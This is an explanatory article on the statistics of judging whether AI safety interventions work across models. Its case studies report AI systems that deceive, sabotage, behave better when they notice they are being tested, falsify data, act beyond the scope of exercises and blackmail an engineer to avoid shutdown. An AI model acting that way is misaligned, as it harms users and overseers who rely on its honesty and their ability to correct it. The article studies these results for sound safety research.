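# What counts as evidence that a safety intervention works across many AI models

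## What it can mean to work across models

A safety intervention is a change that developers make to an AI model, or to the instructions and software around it, to lower the rate of unsafe behaviour. Some interventions retrain the model, while others add a few lines to its instructions or put a checking step between the model and the user. Most studies concern large language models, which answer written requests, and the unsafe behaviour can include giving directions for making a weapon. Training is expensive, so researchers often try an intervention on two to ten models, with one to five training runs on each, and then write that it "works across models". The phrase has at least five meanings, and the same results can support the claim in one sense and undermine it in another.

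In an invented example, a developer gives six models the same extra safety training, once each, and tests each model on the same 200 harmful requests before and after. The effect is the unsafe rate before the training minus the rate after it, in percentage points, so a positive number means the model became safer.

| Model | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
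| A | 30% | 12% | +18 |
| B | 22% | 14% | +8 |
| C | 18% | 13% | +5 |
| D | 12% | 10% | +2 |
| E | 9% | 8% | +1 |
| F | 6% | 10% | −4 |

Readers can summarize these results differently without making a mistake in arithmetic. One might count the models that improved and report success on five out of six. Another might report that the average unsafe rate fell from about 16% to 11%, a drop of nearly a third. The company that runs model F would see a treatment that may have made its product worse. A statistician would add that only the drops on A and B are large enough to stand out from chance.

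### Five claims

The true effects on models A to F, written d1 to d6, are the values that unlimited testing would reveal. The table gives only estimates of them. Each meaning of "works" is a hypothesis about these true effects, and each has a null hypothesis that the data must make implausible before anyone can make the claim.

| The intervention works... | Hypothesis | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
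| on at least one model | some d is above 0 | all six are 0 or below |
| on a named model, say C | d3 > 0 | d3 ≤ 0 |
| on every tested model | all six are above 0 | at least one is 0 or below |
| on average over the tested models | (d1 + ... + d6)/6 > 0 | that average is 0 or below |
| on models not tested | the mean of a wider population is above 0, or d for a new model is above 0 | that mean, or that new d, is 0 or below |

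In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) stated the "at least one" and "every" versions for a related problem, comparing one algorithm with another on many datasets. They considered the first too weak to show consistency and the second often too strict.

The claim that an intervention works on "at least one" model matters when people doubt that it can work at all, and model A alone could establish it here. A pooled analysis can support only this claim while appearing to support a stronger one. Wang and Owen (2015) point out in *Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing* that a meta-analysis (a combined analysis of several studies) would typically reject the hypothesis of no effect if any single study were strong enough.

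A claim that an intervention works on a particular model requires choosing that model before seeing the results. If researchers test six models and then pick the one with the best result, their claim rests on the best of six results. The model's name also has to refer to a fixed version, which is hard to ensure with commercial systems. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A result for "GPT-4" was therefore a result for only one version of it, and providers withdraw old versions.

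An intervention fails the "every tested model" standard if its effect on even one model is zero or negative. The average effect can still be positive despite the loss on F, because A gained so much. The average also depends on how the models are weighted, which authors seldom discuss. Equal weights treat all six models as equally important. If F had 70% of the users and the other five shared the rest evenly, the average effect per user would be slightly negative, about −0.8 points.

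The claim about untested models is different in kind, because the d values in the study can't support it without an assumption about how the six tested models relate to the rest. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) credits this distinction to Larry Hedges and Jack Vevea, who in 1998 separated conditional inference, which is about the studies at hand, from unconditional inference, which extends beyond them. Here, conditional inference is about the tested models, and unconditional inference extends to future ones. Andrew Gelman notes in *Analysis of variance* that, on one common definition, the same effects can change from fixed to random when the goals of the analysis change, even if the data and design stay the same. Whoever compiles the table therefore has to state which models the claim is meant to cover, because readers can't work that out from the table.

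### Where results vary

If the developer repeated the whole exercise, the numbers would come out differently for four separate reasons.

One is the choice of test items. The 200 requests stand in for all the harmful requests that people might send. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, chance in which questions were chosen gives each score a standard deviation of about 5, so a gap of 2 is weak evidence of a real difference. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all items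 like them. According to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), Clark described in 1973 how psychologists drew conclusions about language in general from effects specific to the words they had picked.

A model's answers to the same request vary too, because language models choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models twenty times each, at four temperatures, and had another model label each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got more than one label. Some of that variation comes from changing the temperature and some from the labelling. With the temperature held at its highest setting, the figure still ranged from 12.6% to 23.6%. These differences partly cancel out over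 hundreds of requests, so they affect a verdict on a single request more than an unsafe rate in the table. Asking again and averaging the results is an easy way to reduce them. On a coding test of 164 questions, Wang calculates that averaging, together with comparing two models question by question, lowers the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

The seed is harder to deal with. A seed is one independent training run with its own random start and data order, which is different from asking a finished model again. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model five times on the same harmless data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Randomness in the answers accounts for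 part of that gap, but nine points is still more than the effect on any model in the invented table except A, and the invented developer used one seed per model. Adding test questions does not solve this because, as Wang explains, randomness in answering affects each question separately and averages out, while a training seed can shift many answers together.

The choice of random seed can even change how many models appear to show an effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied a harmful effect of training, in which a model that learns to write insecure code also gives hostile answers to unrelated questions. The study tested 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models showed the effect on both seeds, and three more showed it only on the second, so the count of affected models would have been two using the first seed alone and five using the second.

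The purpose of using several seeds depends on whether a claim is about an artifact, meaning one trained copy of a model, or about the procedure that produced it. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction. It provides 25 copies of the language model BERT that differ only in random start and data order, so that others can test whether an intervention helps on average over such copies. Safety researchers often lack the resources to do the same. *SHARD* (2026) applies a safety training method to seven models, but retraining them all from several seeds was not possible. The paper instead resamples answers from the finished models, and acknowledges that this is no substitute. *DACE* (2026), which compares two safety training methods, uses three seeds per method on one model and single runs on the others.

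A result can be useful even if it comes from only a few seeds. On the core safety tests in *DACE*, the gap between the methods was ten to a hundred times the spread between seeds, so a more refined statistical analysis is unlikely to overturn that result for the model tested. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), a study from outside safety research, reports that the true standard deviation between seeds may be anywhere from 0.52 to 6.3 times the one observed in three runs. An observed spread of 2 points is therefore compatible with a true spread of anywhere from about 1 point to more than 12.

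The last level is the model. All five claims normally generalise over test items and repeated answers, because the 200 particular requests in a test don't matter in themselves. A claim about a training method that others will run again also generalises over seeds. A developer who will release the exact copy that was tested can leave seeds out, and so can someone testing an instruction added to finished models. Only the claim about future models generalises over models.

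### Chance and the two errors

The p-value is the most familiar summary of chance, and people often misread it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define it as the probability of a test result at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the calculation were true, including the hypothesis under test. Model B's unsafe answers fell from 44 in 200 to 28 in 200. If the training had no effect on B, a drop at least that large would occur about 2 times in 100, so the p-value is about 0.02. This does not mean there is a 2% chance that the training had no effect, because the calculation assumes it had none. The calculation also assumes that seeds do not matter and, for simplicity, treats the two rounds of answers as separate samples.

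A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the data do not strongly contradict. If researchers computed such intervals many times with sound assumptions, about 95% of them would contain the true effect. For model C, the interval runs from −2 to +12 points. It includes zero, so the effect is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but it would be wrong to write "no effect on model C" because the interval also includes effects as large as 12 points.

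Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. Suppose the training lowers C's true unsafe rate from 18% to 13%. At the conventional cut-off of p = 0.05, the test detects this drop about 40% of the time with 200 requests and about 87% of the time with 800.

A test of the intervention on one model can go wrong in two ways. A false claim, or type I error, is concluding that the intervention works where it does not. At the 0.05 cut-off, this happens in about 5 of every 100 tests of a useless intervention. A missed effect, or type II error, is failing to conclude that the intervention works where it does, which would happen about 60 times in 100 for model C. Testing more models raises the risk of wrongly claiming that the intervention works on at least one of them, and of missing that it works on all of them. If it works on none, six independent tests produce at least one false claim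 26% of the time, which is why researchers correct for multiple testing. If it works on all six, even independent tests with 80% power will all succeed only 26% of the time.

### Tested models and future models

The same table gives three intervals, depending on what is being estimated. The average effect over these six models is 5 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 8. This is decent evidence, but only about models A to F. Lin, Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-effects model*, recommend estimating this kind of average when studies are few, and they also limit the conclusion to the studies included. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) compares this kind of analysis, done on people rather than models, to a case study.

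If we treat the six models as random draws from a wider population, the estimate of the population's mean effect is still 5, but the interval widens to −3 to +13 because the effects differ so much between models and there are only six of them. More test requests would hardly narrow the interval.

A company with a seventh model wants something else again. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argued that analysts often stop at the mean when the whole distribution of effects matters, and proposed a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a further case should fall. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives it as

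μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²)

where μ̂ is the estimated mean, SE its standard error, τ̂ the estimated between-model spread, and t a multiplier that grows as the number of models shrinks (2.78 for six). With a simple estimate of 6.7 points for the spread, the interval for a seventh model runs from about −16 to +26. The training could help that model a great deal or do it serious harm.

Even this wide interval rests on assumptions that six models are too few to test. It assumes, for example, that true effects follow a bell curve and that the tested models resemble random draws, but researchers pick models that are popular, open or cheap to run. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) acknowledges beside its per-model results that "Models are not random population draws." *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language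 models and security and found what it calls the surrogate fallacy in more than a fifth of them, meaning that their conclusions rest on models unrepresentative of the ones actually in use.

### Who pays for each error

A false claim of safety harms the people who use the model and, if the unsafe behaviour is something like help with a weapon, people who have never used it. It can also lead a developer to relax another safeguard that was preventing harm. A missed gain harms the people whom the abandoned method would have protected. These people are much harder to identify, because incident reports don't link injuries to methods that a laboratory dropped years earlier. Larsen warns that testing each request only once can produce either false reassurance or an undeserved bad mark, depending on the random seed.

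In the invented example, the two possible mistakes harm people who use different products. If the estimates are right, adopting the training for all six models based on the average would give users of model F four more unsafe answers per 100 harmful requests. Rejecting it for all six because of F would deny users of model A a reduction of 18 per 100. The usual statistical settings guard more against false claims than against missed gains. On model C, they allow a 5% chance of a false claim and a 60% chance of missing a real 5-point gain. Convention and the size of the test set determine these rates, regardless of how bad each error would be.

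Researchers can draw a conclusion from rows like these in several ways. Some report each model separately without combining the results, while others report a single average over all the models. Some correct their tests for the number of comparisons. A partial conjunction test checks whether the effect is present in at least a stated number of models. Hierarchical statistical models estimate all the effects together, with partial pooling, and meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies. An equivalence test checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Regulators can also set rules for the evidence they will accept.

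## Anti-scheming training on two models: separate reports and few training runs

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained two models not to scheme and reported each model's results separately. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses "scheming" to mean appearing to share the developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Hobbhahn, one of the researchers, explained in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025) that models of the time could not follow long, coherent secret plans. The study therefore counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

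### The study of o3 and o4-mini

The researchers used a method called deliberative alignment to train o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI already sold. They first showed the model a short set of rules against covert action and collected its attempts at some training tasks. They kept the attempts in which it acted openly and referred to the rules in its reasoning, then trained it to reproduce them without the rules in view. In a last stage of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, the reward depended only on the model's actions, not its reasoning.

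In the core training tasks, the model could succeed only by secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to refuse. The researchers mixed in nearly identical tasks that the model could finish honestly, because otherwise it could earn full reward by refusing everything. The tests, which different researchers built separately, were much broader. They consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated situations, including sabotage, deliberate underperformance and misreported facts.

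| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | +12.6 |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | +8.4 |

Whether the training worked equally well on both models depends on whether the reduction is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Both rates fell about 30-fold, but the drop in percentage points was about 50% larger for o3 than for the other model. The choice of measure matters even more for a further test on conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. This drop is larger in percentage points than either drop in the table, but far smaller as a ratio. OpenAI treats it as the weaker result, but warns that the test used a different method and that the figures are not directly comparable.

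The rates also depend on what the researchers counted as a covert action. According to Hobbhahn, about six people spent several days reading the models' reasoning and counted an action only if the reasoning showed a clear intention to deceive. A looser count would have roughly doubled every rate. That would leave the 30-fold reduction about the same but roughly double the effects in percentage points.

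The researchers' main caveat is that the trained models became better at noticing tests. After training, both models wrote in about 5% of cases that their honesty or alignment was being tested, which for o3 was about twice the earlier rate. To see if this affected the models' behavior, the researchers edited the written reasoning. When they removed remarks about testing and let the model continue, the rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into other reasoning, the rate fell from 24% to 18%. Hobbhahn thinks that awareness of tests very probably can't explain the whole improvement, but that some of the improvement may disappear in real use. More training runs would not settle this, because every trained copy could learn to behave well only in tests.

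OpenAI's announcement gives one rate per model before training and one after, with no number of training runs.

### Per-model results in 2026

OpenAI has continued to report results separately for each model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, gives results for four models on office tasks that can easily lead to harmful mistakes, such as unauthorized payments and data leaks. Each model did the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions about when to stop and ask the user for approval.

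| Model | Bad outcomes without the policy | Bad outcomes with it | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | +12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | +7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | +10.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | +0.4 |

The policy prevented 57% to 63% of the bad outcomes on the three older models and about 12% on Astra. Astra's lower starting rate can't fully explain the difference, because these are proportional reductions. OpenAI trained Astra to take care with consequential actions, so the policy may mostly repeat what the model had already learned. The effect on Astra could also be due to chance. The card doesn't report confidence intervals or the number of tasks, and detecting a true drop from 3.4% to 3.0% with 80% power would take about 30,000 tasks under each condition.

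This comparison does not need several seeds, because the policy is text added to finished models. The same is true of a result in the card from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

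Seeds matter when OpenAI compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 54,218 matched coding tasks from inside the company, an automated monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Randomness in the answers is unlikely to explain that gap. However, OpenAI changed many things between the two models, from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning, and the card's alignment section does not give the number of training runs. The result is therefore good evidence about the released copy of Astra, which is the one people use, on tasks like these, but poor evidence about whether any particular change in training would help again.

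*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports results by training set for models from Anthropic, which develops Claude. The models were tested in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples, with about 85 million tokens (word fragments), lowered it to about 1%. Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice worked equally well.

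Kutasov and colleagues don't say in the text how many seeds they used for these results, although the many variants partly make up for that. They trained separate copies on document sets of different sizes, and the blackmail rate kept falling as the sets grew to 350 million tokens. Such a trend would be unlikely if random variation between runs often moved the rate by 20 points. The evidence for small differences is weaker. When the researchers left out one step in preparing the advice conversations, the rate rose to 2%, which they describe as within the error bars. Leaving out another step raised it to 19%, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

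These experiments don't measure the effect of one intervention on each of many models, which a claim about many models requires. Anthropic used the techniques on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues write that they lack systematic evidence of how the methods scale. They also warn that other companies' models may respond differently.

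A shorter version of the post, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail on this test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. These models shouldn't each count as a separate confirmation, because Anthropic changed several parts of its safety training over this period and trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built to resemble the test. After that training, Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

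### What separate reports leave to the reader

Reporting each model's results separately works well for claims about those particular models. A company that uses GPT-5.6 Terra can look up Terra's result without assuming that Terra resembles the other three models, and readers can see when one model got worse even if the rest improved. But readers still have to decide whether results from two or four models support a general claim, often without knowing how many other models or tests the researchers tried.

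Counting significant results can be misleading. In the invented example of six models, the effect on model B (+8 points) was significant and the effect on model C (+5 points) was not. This doesn't show that the training worked on B and failed on C. The two effects differ by only 3 points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +13, so there is little reason to think that the models responded differently.

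The number of models that show a significant effect also depends on the size of each test. Suppose the training made all six models safer, and each test had the 40% power calculated earlier for model C. On average, only 2.4 models would show a significant effect, so an intervention that worked on all six could easily be reported as working on two.

A per-model report also needs the rates both before and after the intervention. With the confirmation policy, Astra had the lowest rate of bad outcomes in OpenAI's table, but the policy contributed less to Astra's safety than to any other model's. Someone who saw only the rates with the policy might credit it with Astra's good result. The earlier rate also limits how much an intervention can achieve. Before training, o4-mini's rate of covert actions was 8.7%, so no training could have lowered it by more than 8.7 points.

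In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) made a related case for testing every model before and after developers add safeguards. The first test would measure the model's dangerous capabilities, in case someone bypasses the safeguards or steals the unprotected model. The second would measure how well the safeguards hold. When they surveyed company reports in 2025, they found that most companies published results from only one of the two tests.

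Bowen and colleagues illustrated the point with four models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% of the questions right, and Gemini got about 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of a set of dangerous requests, while o1 and Gemini complied with fewer than 15%. If the safeguards on both o1 and Gemini failed, o1 could give an attacker more help, even though the two look about equally safe on compliance alone. The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough not to trigger the filters. They recommend that government institutes get that access, under strict security.

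One of their tests measures capability and the other measures compliance, so subtracting one score from the other does not give the effect of a safeguard. To find that effect, researchers have to measure the same unsafe behaviour twice, as the anti-scheming study did.

### How large an effect a few seeds can confirm

Suppose researchers train several copies of a model with the intervention, match each with a control run, and calculate the effect in each pair. A paired t-test compares the average effect with its standard error:

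t = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the average effect, n is the number of seeds, and s is the standard deviation of the effect across seeds. At the two-sided 5% level, t must exceed 12.7 with two seeds, 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five. The threshold is so high for two seeds because two values give a very poor estimate of s. Dividing each threshold by √n gives the value the average effect must exceed, in units of s.

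| Seeds per model | One model | One of six models, corrected | One of six models, shared spread | Lowest possible p, sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 54 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

This test requires s, which can't be calculated from a single training run. The second column applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% equally among the six tests.

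Results from the five training runs by Fraser and colleagues spanned nine points, which suggests a standard deviation across seeds of about 4 points. With that much spread, an average effect would need to be about 36 points to be significant with two seeds, 10 with three and 5 with five. With three seeds, the 12.6-point effect on o3 would then be significant, but the 8.4-point effect on o4-mini would not. The real spread for anti-scheming training could be smaller, since rates close to zero have little room to vary.

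These thresholds apply to the observed effect. To have an 80% chance of passing with three seeds, the true effect must be larger, about 3.3 seed standard deviations.

*EVAF* (Han, 2026) gives a real example from outside safety research. Han trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to retain facts about a persona, then checked how often they appeared in its writing without a reminder. They appeared 54% of the time on average with the training and 1% without it, but the result was not significant because there were only four seeds and their results varied widely, with a reported spread of 44 points. If that figure is the standard deviation, the effect was 1.2 seed standard deviations, and significance with four seeds requires 1.6. With six seeds, the same average and spread would have been significant. The training may well have a large effect that depends heavily on the seed, which matters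 to anyone who plans to train only one copy.

Researchers who test several models can get more from the same runs by estimating the seed spread jointly. Three seeds on one model give two degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the spread), while three seeds on each of six models give twelve. If the spread is about the same on all six, a shared estimate lowers the required effect from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.3. That is nearly as good as running five seeds on every model and estimating each spread separately, and it takes 18 pairs of runs instead of 30. Each model's effect is still estimated separately, whereas partial pooling also draws the effects toward their average.

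The assumption of equal spread can fail, though, because an unsafe rate near 50% can vary much more than one near 1%. If one model varies far more than the others, the shared estimate will be too small for it, and chance results on that model will pass too often. Three seeds per model are too few to check the assumption reliably.

The t-test also assumes that effects follow a bell curve across seeds. A sign-flip test assumes only that, if the intervention does nothing, each seed's effect is equally likely to be positive or negative. Researchers can then list every combination of signs and see how unusual theirs is. Three seeds give only eight combinations. Even if all three effects are large and positive, three negative effects of the same sizes would be just as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. It takes six seeds to get below 0.05, and eight with a correction for six models.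 The t-test can reach significance with three seeds only because it assumes a bell curve, and three runs are too few to check that assumption.

When an intervention lowers unsafe rates almost to zero, a developer may care less about the average than about how often a training run fails altogether. If o3 and o4-mini had one run each and both count as successes, the data can't rule out a failure rate as high as 78%, because two successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time at that rate. The researchers also trained a copy of o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5, then repeated the anti-scheming training on it. The copy became much less likely to sabotage GPT-5, although they could still find cases. Counting that as a third success would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 63%, and five successes out of five would lower it to 45%.

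### Why repeated answers do not replace seeds or tasks

Running a finished model again costs much less than training another copy or writing new tests, so studies can contain thousands of answers from very few training runs. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show what goes wrong when researchers count every answer as independent evidence. They simulated a model attempting 20 tasks 20 times each. Its success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks, and its overall success rate was 48%.

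Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.025. An analysis that recognises that they come from only 20 tasks gives 0.073, almost three times as much. In terms of a 95% interval, the first runs from about 43% to 53% and the second from about 34% to 63%. The correct variance of the average has two parts:

SE² = v/M + q/(N × M)

M is the number of tasks, N is the number of attempts at each task, v is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and q is the average variance of a single attempt. More attempts at each task shrink only the part that depends on q. In this example, unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would still leave a standard error of about 0.065, while attempting 400 different tasks once each would lower it to 0.025.

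The larger standard error applies to a claim about tasks of this kind in general. For these 20 tasks alone, the standard error is about 0.020, so 0.025 is wrong for both claims. Milletarì and Kundu add that the calculation treats the tasks as independent draws from a wider population, and that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks. In the anti-scheming study, the 180 or more situations belong to 26 evaluations, and situations within one evaluation may resemble one another. Counting them as independent tests could make the results look too precise.

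Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra include many more repeats. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The rate for that task is therefore known quite precisely, at between about 0.10% and 0.27%, but the result covers only one task and one trained model. According to OpenAI, Apollo did not consider the low rates in its tests substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had little time for testing and the model often remarked that it was being evaluated.

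The same formula works for seeds if M stands for the number of trained copies and N for the number of answers from each. Suppose researchers train three copies, collect 1,000 answers from each, and find an average unsafe rate of 15%. If the standard deviation across seeds is 4 points, the standard error is about 2.4 points. Treating all 3,000 answers as independent would give only about 0.7. Collecting ten times as many answers from the same copies would lower the standard error only from 2.4 to 2.3, whereas training three more copies would lower it to 1.7.

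## Safety instructions on six models: correcting for many comparisons

When researchers report each model's results separately, readers have to count the models on which an intervention worked, and some of those apparent successes can be due to chance. Researchers can reduce this problem by requiring stronger evidence from each test when they run several. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) did this in *Mind the GAP*, which measured how a few sentences of safety instructions changed the behaviour of six models.

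The models worked as agents that could use software tools, for example to query a database or export a document. Each agent had an office role in one of six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, human resources, law or computer infrastructure. A user asked for something forbidden, such as everything on file about the patients in a drug trial. Each field had seven such requests, some of which used a trick, such as a false claim to be a senior official, while others were direct. The tools were fake and always returned data. Under fixed rules, a response was unsafe if the model attempted any forbidden action, even if its written reply was a refusal.

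Each model received the same requests under three sets of instructions. The neutral version told the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety version added three sentences, including an order to "verify that the requested action is authorized and appropriate for your role". The tool-encouraging version told the model to call tools first and use all of them. This comparison, like the one for OpenAI's confirmation policy, does not need several training seeds.

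| Model | Unsafe, neutral | Unsafe, safety version | Effect (points) | Range of effects over the six fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | +15 | +2 to +31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | +42 | +21 to +59 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | +24 | +9 to +56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | +17 | +8 to +29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | +34 | +17 to +59 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | +37 | +27 to +52 |

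The safety version lowered the unsafe rate in all 36 combinations of model and field. Claude had the smallest drop in percentage points, but because its unsafe rate started at only 20%, that drop removed about three quarters of its unsafe responses. DeepSeek's slightly larger drop removed about a fifth of its unsafe responses.

Most of the improvement came from models making no tool call more often. GPT-5.2 made no tool call in 22% of cases under the neutral version and in 67% under the safety version. When it did call a tool, the share of safe cases rose only from 11% to 15%, and for Kimi that share fell from 14% to 13%. This comparison is imperfect because the instructions also change which requests lead to a tool call. Doing nothing is a good response to a forbidden request, but a company would also want to know whether the agents still did their permitted work. The study included permitted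 tasks, but used them to check for false alarms in the scoring rules, not to measure whether the models finished the work.

### Eighteen tests and a stricter cut-off

The researchers planned 18 tests, one for each pair of instruction versions on each of the six models. If the instructions made no difference and the tests were independent, the usual cut-off of 0.05 would give a 60% chance of at least one false positive. With the Bonferroni correction, each p-value had to be below 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. All 18 p-values were below the usual cut-off, and 16 were below the corrected one. The other two came from comparing the neutral and tool-encouraging versions, with p = 0.007 for Claude and p = 0.017 for Kimi.

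Of the 18 tests, 16 passed, but only six compare the safety version with the neutral one, which is the most direct test of whether safety instructions work. All six of those passed. Another six compare the safety version with the tool-encouraging one, so part of each gap may come from the encouragement. The remaining six do not involve the safety version. The tests also count changes in either direction, so the 16 that passed include an unexpected result for DeepSeek. Its unsafe rate was 29 points lower under the tool-encouraging version than under the neutral one, apparently because the model made fewer tool calls of every kind.

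The pooled tests also understate the uncertainty because they count every response as independent, as in the simulation by Milletarì and Kundu. Each test compares about 756 responses under one version with about 756 under another, but those responses come from only 84 different prompts (seven requests in each of six fields, each in two wordings). The model answered each prompt nine times, three times under each of three monitoring arrangements that made no detectable difference to what it attempted.

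For Grok, the pooled calculation gives the 24-point effect a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the model always behaved the same way on a given prompt, its nine answers would provide no more information than one, and the standard error would be about 7.4 points. The pooled tests also don't account for both versions using the same prompts. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt would recover some of the lost precision, though probably not all.

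Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that repeated runs are not independent. As a check, they randomly kept one run per configuration, which left about 84 responses per model and version, and did this 100 times. Of the 16 comparisons, 13 stayed significant, including all six between the neutral and safety versions. They do not give the cut-off for this check. With 84 responses per version, DeepSeek's rates give a p-value of about 0.016, so the cut-off was probably 0.05, not 0.0028.

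### Three corrections, step by step

Suppose researchers test an intervention on six models and get one-sided p-values of 0.001, 0.009, 0.020, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.40. The tests are one-sided, so they can detect only improvements in safety, and checking for harm requires a different rule. Without a correction, five of the six models show a statistically significant improvement at the 5% level. Three common corrections set stricter thresholds.

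| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, for every model, so only the first passes. The second misses by less than 0.001. The method controls the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false claim across all the tests. If the intervention is useless on all six models, each has at most a 0.05/6 chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes can't exceed the sum of those six chances, which is at most 5%. This holds no matter how the tests depend on one another.

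Holm's method, which dates from 1979, tests the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the limit after each pass. The first model meets its limit of 0.05/6. Five models remain, so the next limit is 0.05/5, or 0.010, and the second model passes with 0.009. The third model's limit is 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and it fails with 0.020. The procedure stops at the first failure, so only two models pass, whatever the p-values of the remaining three.

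Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni even though it relaxes the limit as models pass. Suppose the intervention is useless on three of the six models. Before the procedure passes the first of these three, it can have passed at most the three models on which the intervention works. At least three models therefore remain, so the limit is at most 0.05/3. A false claim requires at least one of the three models on which the intervention is useless to have a p-value below that limit, and the chance of this is at most three times 0.05/3, or 5%. This holds however the models' results depend on one another, and Holm never passes fewer models than Bonferroni. Bonferroni's one advantage is that it easily produces a matching confidence interval for each model.

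All 18 comparisons in *Mind the GAP* would have been significant under the Holm correction. After the first 16, two tests remain, so the limit is 0.025 for Claude's p-value of 0.007 and then 0.05 for Kimi's 0.017. The headline figure of 16 therefore depends on the researchers' choice of the Bonferroni correction.

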